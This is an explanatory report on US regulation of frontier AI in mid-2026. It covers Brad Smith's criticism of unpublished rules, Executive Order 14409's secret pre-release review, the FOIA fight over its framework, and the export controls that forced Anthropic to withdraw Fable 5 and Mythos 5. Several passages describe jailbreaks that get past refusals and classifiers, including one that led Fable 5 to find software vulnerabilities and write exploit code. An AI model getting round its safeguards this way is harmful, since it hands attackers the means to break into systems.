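# Microsoft's July 2026 call for transparent US AI rules and its stake in the dispute

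## What Brad Smith said in July 2026 and what led to it

In July 2026 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, criticised how the United States government was regulating advanced artificial intelligence (AI). He told Fortune magazine that the country had "regulation without transparent or complete rules". The month before, the Commerce Department had forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two new models by using an export control, a legal limit on sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Officials had then asked Anthropic's rival OpenAI to hold back the general release of its new GPT-5.6 models.

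Smith gave the interview on the sidelines of the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, and Nolan (2026) reported it on July 9 in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, ran the summit from July 7 to 10, the same week as a UN meeting of governments on AI governance. Before the summit, ITU (2026) listed Smith as a featured speaker and Microsoft as one of six top-tier sponsors. Smith also spoke there about how satellite images and predictive models help governments prepare for disasters (GZERO Media, 2026).

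Smith, a lawyer by training, joined Microsoft in 1993, became its general counsel in 2002 and spent the next decade resolving its antitrust disputes with governments around the world, according to the ITU profile *Commissioner — Brad Smith*. He now leads about 2,000 staff in business, legal and corporate affairs and speaks for the company on public policy. Under him, Microsoft has sued the US government several times over customers' privacy and immigrants' rights.

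Microsoft builds its own AI models, but much of its role in the industry comes from Azure, its cloud business, which rents out computing power and access to AI models. Edwards (2025) reported in *AI won't become a bubble* that OpenAI had agreed that year to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also resells Anthropic's models. Both developers that the government had restrained in June were therefore Microsoft's business partners.

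### Frontier models, cloud access and jailbreaks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the most advanced ones. People can use the same model to draft contracts, write software or work through a problem in biology. In June 2026, frontier models included GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials worried most about these models' ability to find weaknesses in software, because criminals can use it to break into a bank's systems, though security teams can also use it to repair them.

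Customers of these companies do not receive a copy of the model, which stays on servers in a data centre. The customer's software sends each request there over the internet through an API (application programming interface, a channel by which one program uses another) and gets the answer back the same way. The developer can run this service itself or sell it through a cloud company. Anthropic does both, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists Amazon's cloud unit AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as outlets alongside the company's own platform.

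This arrangement spares customers the cost of running a very large model, but it also means they can lose access to a model within hours. On the evening of June 12, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "all users in all regions", the British broadcaster LBC reported. Customers could still switch to Anthropic's older, weaker models, but nobody outside Anthropic could keep the new ones running.

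A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, smaller AI systems that inspect the conversation and block whatever looks harmful. Unusual phrasing can sometimes get a request past both. Some jailbreaks unlock one particular behaviour, but a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of behaviours, and Anthropic considers this kind the most worrying. The company also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If so, governments need a way to decide which jailbreaks are serious enough to act on.

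The two withdrawn products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public with heavy safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of organisations for defensive security work.

### From the executive order to the interview

The events that Smith was reacting to took a little over five weeks.

- June 2: President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models.
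- June 12: The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.
- June 26: OpenAI, at the government's request, opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of "trusted partners" only.
- July 1: Fable 5 returned, one day after the government lifted the export controls.
- July 9: OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, and Fortune published the interview with Smith.

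Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on June 9. The public had access to the model for three days, then lost it for almost three weeks. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

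OpenAI's case was different because no order compelled the company. Fortune (2026) noted at the time that OpenAI described its position as voluntary. But OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not want such restricted launches to become normal. After the 13-day preview, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) described the outcome as government approval, which seems at odds with a voluntary process.

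Fortune published the interview online at 3 a.m. Eastern time on the day of that release, so when Smith spoke, customers had regained access to Fable 5 but most were still waiting for GPT-5.6.

### Smith's five claims

Smith's criticism contains five separate claims, and they do not all stand or fall together.

Smith began by defending the government's intervention against Fable 5. He said officials had received information that led them to see an urgent cybersecurity risk, and added, "when the government gets that information, I think it’s right to act". This put him at odds with Anthropic, whose models Microsoft sells. Anthropic obeyed the order but denied that a narrow jailbreak was reason enough to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. Outsiders had little evidence for judging who was right. The government had not disclosed its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations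 Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the risk down. Smith's support for the government is best read as conditional on the information being as serious as officials believed.

He also said that frontier models need an assessment before release, according to Nolan's paraphrase, which doesn't specify who should do the assessing or whether a bad result should stop a launch. This could mean as little as a developer testing its own model and inviting others to help. Anthropic had already done that with Fable 5. By its own account, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The government still acted against the model three days after it went on sale. An assessment before release would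 have changed the events of June only if the result had carried an agreed consequence, such as a pass that officials would respect or a failure that would delay the launch.

Smith's third claim was that the government, having decided to act, found that it "only had one regulatory tool it could use", an export control. He thought the tool was a poor fit because, in his view, officials wanted the model withdrawn from everyone but had power only over foreigners' access. Nolan cites unnamed legal experts who said that export controls were not designed for a model the public reaches through an API, and that the order might not have survived a court challenge. Whether the government had other tools depends on the statutes, and Smith's statement alone does not settle it.

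Fourth comes the remark that gave the interview its headline, that the rules are neither transparent nor complete.

Smith drew a commercial conclusion from these events: "Without rules, businesses can’t plan." June offered examples involving developers, their customers and cloud companies. Anthropic lost its main new product three days after launch because of an order that took effect immediately, although Smith said officials had first asked the company to withdraw the model and it had refused. OpenAI could tell its customers only that general release would follow "in the coming weeks". Cloud companies were in an even worse position because they depended on both the government and the developer. When the controls ended, Anthropic said Fable 5 would return to its own services on July 1, but for AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry it promised only to restore access as quickly as possible.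 Smith said foreign buyers would also want certainty of supply before they bought American services.

The planning claim is plausible, and Microsoft has the most direct stake in it. It does not depend on the first claim, because a government can be right to withdraw a dangerous product and still do it in a way that leaves every other seller unsure how to plan.

### Rules that are hidden and rules that are missing

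Rules are not "transparent" when they exist but outsiders cannot read them, and publishing them fixes that. If no rule or legal power covers the case at hand, the rules are not "complete." Someone must then write a new rule and, where an agency lacks the power to enforce it, Congress must pass a new law.

Both faults were present in July 2026. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic is a clear case of the first, because it had immediate legal effect on a product in worldwide use and the public could not read it. Executive Order 14409 is another case, though it is open about its secrecy. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models. A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and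 the government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate". A company without access to the results cannot work out in advance whether its next model will fall under the review, though there may be good reasons for the secrecy, since a published test of hacking skill could help attackers.

The rules on jailbreaks are one example of an incomplete rule. On June 30 Anthropic said that "governments have no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak, and announced that it was drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. If officials had no such measure, disclosure could not have shown Anthropic on June 11 how severe a jailbreak had to be before the government would intervene. The order leaves another gap because its review is voluntary. Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,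 or permitting requirement". The order therefore gives officials no power to act against a developer that declines to take part, or that takes part and then ignores their advice.

Some of the trouble fits neither description, because the government was still writing the rules. The order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the voluntary framework for the review, and Smith spoke before that deadline. OpenAI described its restricted launch as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on that framework and on "a repeatable process for future model releases". To that extent, Smith was criticising the system for being unfinished. But this only partly excuses the government, because the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic without waiting for the framework, and officials did not publish the document when they finished it in August.

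Nolan noted that the government had not disclosed its criteria for choosing trusted partners, the organisations allowed to use a new model before the public, or which models it would examine next. Officials may have written criteria and kept them private, or they may have decided each case as it came. OpenAI and Anthropic had gone through two different processes within weeks of each other, which makes the second explanation more likely but does not prove it. The effect on a company planning a launch is the same either way, but the difference matters to anyone proposing a remedy, because a duty to publish criteria would achieve little if none exist.

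### What Smith was objecting to

Smith objected to how the government was regulating AI, not to regulation itself. He began the sentence that gave Fortune its headline by complaining that everyone is reluctant to say there should be regulation. He argued that the United States already had regulation and should admit it and write the rules down. He said the government should avoid being heavy-handed but keep "enough of a touch that you can do what needs to be done".

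Short versions of the interview left some of this out. *The problem with U.S. AI policy* (Nusca, 2026), Fortune's newsletter the next day, ran the item under a heading about a lack of transparency. The Next Web's *Microsoft's Brad Smith* (2026) had a headline about "rules nobody can read". Both mention the hidden rules but leave out the missing ones, so a reader could think Smith was asking only for disclosure, or for less government. The Next Web also reworded several of Smith's sentences while leaving them in quotation marks, and it reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, took the opposite side at the same summit. In Nolan's account, Benioff agreed with Smith, felt "good" about the government's decision and thought Europe had mistaken a security measure for a hostile act.

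Smith's other statements that year also supported more regulation, but of a kind that leaves companies free to keep building. In mid-June, a few days after the order to Anthropic, he was scornful of technology leaders who wanted a global treaty to slow AI down. His advice to anyone who thought the technology was moving too fast, reported in Axios' *Microsoft's Brad Smith on AI-era jobs* (2026), was to "take your foot off the accelerator yourself". By October he was complaining that AI faced fewer safety rules than milk and calling for global regulation with an emergency brake, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*. He also wanted the law to require companies to write incident reports, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns*.

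## The government's review of new AI models and its unpublished rules

Smith was not the first to complain that the government was regulating AI by unpublished rules. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described a "shadow AI policy" in which the White House intervened with one company after another without spelling out what it wanted. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, told Politico that the country now had an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models, according to PYMNTS. Khan had served under the rival party, but neither he nor Axios sold cloud services, so Microsoft's commercial interest cannot fully explain the complaint.

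Whether the complaint is fair depends on which rules one means. Some of them have been in the Federal Register since June 5.

### What Executive Order 14409 lays down

President Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on May 21. He rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before any other trusted partner received it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. BGR found only one other notable change, the addition of the Secretary of Commerce to the chain of officials whom the drafters had to consult. The firm's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the order was otherwise much the same as the drafts. He noted that companies still feared a voluntary system would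 later become mandatory.

Section 3 of the order governs the review. It gave the job of building a test and a framework to the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service.

A model is covered if its score reaches a threshold on the classified benchmark, which is a set of hacking tasks. The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. The wording is not entirely clear on whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model, but either way an intelligence official makes the final decision. Section 3 also covers less than the public debate might suggest, since it would exclude a model with dangerous knowledge of biology but only ordinary hacking skill.

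The voluntary part, the framework, lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered, and then give officials access to it under agreed terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government also choose together which trusted partners get the model early. The stated aim is to protect critical infrastructure. Another section of the order says agencies should help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools.

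In the Federal Register text, the government's access period of up to 30 days ends on the date when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", which comes before the public launch. Press accounts usually say only that access lasts up to 30 days before release. Section 3 doesn't limit how long the partners may then have the model to themselves, so even if a developer followed the order exactly, the public could wait an unspecified time beyond the 30 days.

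Section 3 ends with the clause that disclaims any mandatory licensing. The administration conceded less than it seems with this clause because, as Just Security pointed out, it could not lawfully have created a compulsory permit without a statute, and the order invokes none. A separate clause, standard in executive orders, provides that the order creates no right enforceable against the government. A developer that thinks officials have misapplied section 3 therefore cannot sue under it, though it could still challenge an action that officials took under another law.

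When Smith spoke, the public information covered who ran the review, what it was meant to measure and roughly how long it could take, but not what a company would need to know to predict a result.

### How the review of GPT-5.6 worked

OpenAI showed officials its launch plans for GPT-5.6 and what the models could do while agencies were still writing the framework. Officials then asked for a restricted launch. In a June 26 post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Altman called it "bad news" that the restricted preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". In its milder official announcement, OpenAI objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks.

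OpenAI did not name the partners. It wrote only that their participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials approved each name or just received a list. The partners got the models through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, while ordinary ChatGPT users had to wait. Bloomberg counted 20 partners with access through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. That figure covers only Bedrock, so the total may have been higher.

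No published government standard applied to any of this. The only relevant public threshold was OpenAI's. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for hacking, and OpenAI reported that Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, did not reach it. In tests on the code of two web browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete attack on its own. Officials still asked for the restricted launch, so they were either applying a stricter threshold than OpenAI's or deciding without one.

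OpenAI also gave its own reasons for caution in the same announcement. It said that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and it cited this uncertainty as grounds for a phased release. An outsider cannot tell how much of the delay came from the company's judgment and how much from the government's request.

The preview ended informally, as it had begun, and the government published no decision or reasons. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch", and the public got the models the next day. In his remark about "many changes", Altman did not say which changes officials had asked for or whether the launch depended on them. The order's 30-day period comes before partners receive a model, so it did not cover the thirteen days of partner-only access. The order sets no time limit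 for that later stage.

By July 21, Google too had said that it gave the government a new model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before releasing it. Developers were therefore submitting models for review before rules for the review existed, which supports Smith's account of the situation that month.

### The framework that the White House finished in August

On August 3 a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline", but would not reveal what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. The administration's defenders could no longer answer that the rules were unfinished, as they could have in July.

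Most of what the public knows about the document's contents comes from people briefed on the White House meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* cites them as saying that the document defines a covered frontier model as one that has state-of-the-art capabilities, poses national security risks and is closed-source, meaning the public can't download it. The sources found no clear definition of "state of the art" or of a national security risk.

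If this account is right, the framework's definition differs from the order's, which is based only on hacking ability. The framework's definition would be broader because it covers other threats to national security, but narrower because it excludes open models. Nobody outside the process can say how the two definitions relate.

Axios also learned that the government would keep the models in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. A mix of administration officials would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were close to public release. This makes sense for testing, because an early version may lack the safeguards of the released one, but it also means that any objection comes when it could delay a planned launch.

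Axios reported that during the 30 days "employees would be limited from accessing models". This wording doesn't make clear whose employees. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026), Nolan took it to mean the developer's own staff. That would be a serious burden, because AI companies use their unreleased models for their own work. But the order lists protection against "insider-risk" among the terms on which the government gets access, so the limit may apply to government employees instead. The two readings would place very different burdens on a developer, and publishing the text would probably settle which is right.

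Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said the framework relies on companies taking part because they want to be in the government's "good graces".

The White House gave little reason for keeping the document private. The official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order does not require publication, but the official's statement offered no security argument for withholding the document. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called the decision "baffling". Forlini found it unclear whether officials were protecting national security or did not want advice from outside experts.

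Some secrecy may be reasonable, because a description of where the government stores unreleased models and who can access them could help a thief. That risk would justify cutting those passages from the document, but it seems a weaker reason to withhold the definition of "state of the art".

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the AI governance consultant Michelle De Mooy cites older export rules as a precedent. For decades the government has published technical thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy would like officials to publish equivalent thresholds for AI. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can count the bits in a key but there is no agreed unit for hacking skill. The usual substitute is the amount of computing power used in training.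 De Mooy concedes that this is only a rough screen, since a little additional training can change what a model can do without pushing it over the threshold. Even so, developers would know more than they do now if the government published a plain description of the abilities that trigger a review.

### The August 4 meeting and the companies left outside

The day after the announcement, officials briefed companies on the framework at the White House. Forlini listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies", and was the first to report that Microsoft was there. Nolan also listed Google. Coleman (2026) wrote in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, met the companies. Nolan reported that the companies in attendance agreed to the arrangement.

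For Microsoft, part of Smith's complaint was out of date within four weeks. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Microsoft among the companies that would know the details while the public would not. The secrecy Smith had criticised now gave his company knowledge that uninvited competitors lacked. He spoke before the framework existed, so this does not make his July statement insincere, but "not transparent" describes the situation of the public and uninvited companies much better than Microsoft's. If the key terms were as vague as the people briefed on the meetings said, even the invited companies lacked full clarity.

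It is unclear how many smaller companies got in. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room, which is hard to reconcile with Forlini's list unless officials held several sessions. Axios heard that the framework would probably exclude many companies with less advanced systems.

Smaller labs fear that a few dominant firms are shaping the rules in private and that the result will favour those firms' products. The framework appears to exclude developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Some of these developers told Nolan that they did not know whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to. Exclusion could help those trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would avoid the delay of a review. But some expect customers to drift towards closed models that have a reputation for being "government-approved".

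That is a prediction, and none of the complaints included evidence of a lost customer. It is plausible for buyers such as banks and hospitals, which have to justify their choice of supplier. The exclusion also leaves out the open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are the Chinese releases that worry US officials most. However, a voluntary American review would have had little influence over those companies.

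On September 9 a 28-member coalition took the complaint to the president. Its members ranged from the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. Americans for Responsible Innovation and colleagues' *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that a framework shared only with the largest companies could influence market structure and "enable regulatory capture", in which regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit. The groups accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions, but they wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process operates.

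### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the abuse of executive power, asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. On September 1, it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

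The government's first response came quickly, in mid-September, but officials had blacked out nearly all of its 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that he learned little from the pages beyond the names of two White House technology officials who had taken part in the exchanges.

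Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce the key documents despite that agreement. The government refused in a letter dated October 30, which came with an index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a small news site, gives the fullest account. The government had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full.

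One of the records is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. Officials withheld it under Exemption 1 of the Act, which protects only properly classified information, and warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". In August, however, the White House official had defended keeping the framework private by saying that unclassified things need not be broadcast. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, though part of the document may have been classified all along, or officials may have classified it later.

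The government also cited Exemption 5, which covers presidential communications, lawyers' advice and internal deliberation. The protection for deliberation is meant for drafts and discussions that come before a decision, so it does not clearly apply to a framework that the White House had called complete.

Another 28 records, dated from June 25 to September 17, identify trusted partners. Most are emails from officials telling AI labs which partners they had cleared to use a covered model before release. "Cleared" is stronger than OpenAI's "shared with the government" and suggests that officials could refuse a name. But the index does not link the emails to particular models, so some may concern Anthropic's Mythos 5, which returned to a limited set of partners on June 26, the day the GPT-5.6 preview began. The government says it is withholding the names because they come from confidential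 customer lists.

If the lists came from developers, these large companies were proposing their existing customers and officials were approving them. A hospital or university that wasn't an important customer of any developer would then have had little chance of being listed, however much it needed the model. The order's joint selection of partners allows this method, but no published criteria confirm that it was used.

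The last record is a draft of an executive order on AI security dated May 24, three days after the cancelled signing. It includes a discussion of legal authorities with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Protect Democracy had asked for the legal justification for the framework, and the government cited this draft as the record that covers it. The government disclosed the draft's date and page count but withheld the draft too.

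Events after July 2026 proved Smith right as far as the public was concerned. By the end of October the government was arguing in a lawsuit that nobody outside it was entitled to read any part of the framework, which was still unpublished in early December.

### What outsiders still cannot learn

The details of the review fall into four groups, and only in the second does the order itself call for secrecy.

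| Detail of the review | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Agencies in charge, role of the NSA director, access for up to 30 days, joint selection of partners, no-licensing clause | Published in the order |
| Hacking benchmark and the threshold for a covered frontier model | Classified |
| Text of the framework, names of trusted partners, internal analysis of legal authority | Withheld by choice; officials described the framework as unclassified in August but later cited a national security exemption |
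| Criteria for choosing partners, effect of a missed deadline, route of appeal | Unknown; officials may not have written any |

Secrecy about the threshold makes launches hard to plan, while keeping the partner list secret also creates a risk of favouritism. De Mooy said in early August that roughly 100 organisations had access. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, gives a deliberately extreme example in which officials make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, reject its Democratic counterpart, and tell nobody. Conner offers no evidence that this kind of favouritism has happened, but argues that the public would have no way to find out.

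The public also does not know what happens if the 30 days run out before officials finish. On a plain reading of the order, the developer decides, because the period is counted back from the developer's planned release date and no clause requires it to wait for permission. In June, however, OpenAI held back the general release until the administration agreed. The framework could follow either the order's wording or what happened in June. De Mooy argues that a release should go ahead when time expires unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why.

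No appeal process is visible either. On August 3 five Democratic senators asked the administration what notice an affected company would get, whether it could submit technical evidence and how it could seek reconsideration. They also asked how officials would treat developers with comparable models consistently, which companies cannot check for themselves while the decisions are secret. Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner and colleagues' *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

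Outsiders may even be getting less information than before the order. De Mooy writes that days after Trump signed it, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to stop publishing reports on its model assessments. Those reports were one of the few ways customers could see what the government had found in a model.

Foreign governments are in much the same position as the smaller American labs. In August it was unclear whether any of them could become trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply. Two months later, Conner's (2026) article for the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, still listed as unanswered which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, and whether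 it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

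## How export controls took Anthropic's models off the market

The executive order of June 2 gave officials no power over a developer that turned them down. Ten days later, they used export-control law to get Fable 5 off the market. Smith said this was the only regulatory tool the government had and that it was a poor fit. Most lawyers who have written about the case agree that it was a poor fit. It is harder to settle whether it was the only tool, because that depends on what officials were trying to do.

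### The law on exports and the power to act by letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

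BIS publishes most of its controls, but it can also impose one by writing privately to a single company. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter because it informs the company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. It takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a federal rule. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, often as a first step towards a public restriction.

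Under US export law, any release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export." For example, if an engineer in California shows controlled designs to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, the law treats this as an export to China. US citizens and green-card holders do not count as foreign.

The June 12 directive was an "is informed" letter that used the deemed-export rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* confirms the legal form from the letter's text, which Bloomberg obtained and published on June 16. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies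 the same form.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a provision of the 2018 Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export-control expert told Reuters the department had never used this power. The other was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote in the letter that officials feared this, but he did not explain what those users would do with the models.

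### Why a ban on foreigners became a shutdown for everyone

Nothing in the letter stopped Americans from using the models. They lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from everyone else.

The ban covered a Canadian student in Chicago as much as one in Toronto, so blocking foreign countries would not have been enough. Anthropic would have needed to know each user's citizenship or immigration status. An online service typically has a user's email address, payment card details and rough location, none of which proves nationality. Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

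Business customers made the problem worse, because one API account can serve thousands of people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that companies had built the models into internal tools and autonomous agents. A foreign contractor could therefore use Fable 5 without logging in to an Anthropic product.

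The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" and left Anthropic no time to ask its business customers to certify who their users were, as it might have done with a few weeks' notice. Any request Anthropic answered after the letter arrived might have come from a foreign national, so the only safe course was to answer none. Both models were off by about 10 p.m. Eastern time.

The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such controls could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The ban had the least effect on the countries Lutnick was worried about. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries, so the new restriction mainly affected allies and foreigners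 living in the United States. A determined spy could have got past the existing block with a false identity, but could also have got past the new ban by claiming to be American.

### From Amazon's warning to the return of access

Officials were uneasy about Anthropic's foreign customers before Fable 5 launched. Anthropic was sharing its Mythos models with selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the government approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. Citing the Washington Post, they add that officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China, and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before the Fable 5 launch. According to a source close to Anthropic, it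 quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

The events that led directly to the letter took about two days. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call about something else to White House officials, who referred him to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary leading the administration's response to Mythos. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

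An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The models were still running when the deadline passed at about 2:30 p.m., and the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

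Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent him twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence supported the order, whether the department had first asked Anthropic to pause or fix the model, and what would get the controls lifted.

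Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it has fewer safeguards. In a June 26 letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

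Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the jailbreak. The company says the classifier works in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on July 1.

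The settlement letter reserves the department's right to reimpose the requirement if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments. The law firm commentary Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic's customers got no protection, and Smith had this kind of uncertainty in mind when he said businesses could not plan.

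### Rival accounts of why officials acted

The people involved agree on most of the timeline but disagree about what it means. In the table, the administration's account comes from David Sacks, its outside adviser, and from Lutnick's letter.

| Point in dispute | Anthropic | The administration | Brad Smith |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What officials asked for | Both models down within 90 minutes, according to a company source | A fix for the jailbreak, or withdrawal of the model | Withdrawal of Fable 5 |
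| How Anthropic answered | It argued that the finding was minor | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused | It said it would not |
| How serious the jailbreak was | Narrow, and other public models could do the same | It made a "cyber weapon" operable | Urgent, judging by what the government had been told |
| Why the order named foreigners | The letter gave no specific details | Foreign military intelligence might get the models | Officials wanted everyone cut off and had no other tool |

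Anthropic's account is based on its own tests. When it made its first statement, the government had given it only verbal evidence, and it was working from a report it believed was the basis of the order. By June 30 it had tried to reproduce the findings, and several weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write it too. The June 12 statement had not mentioned this code.

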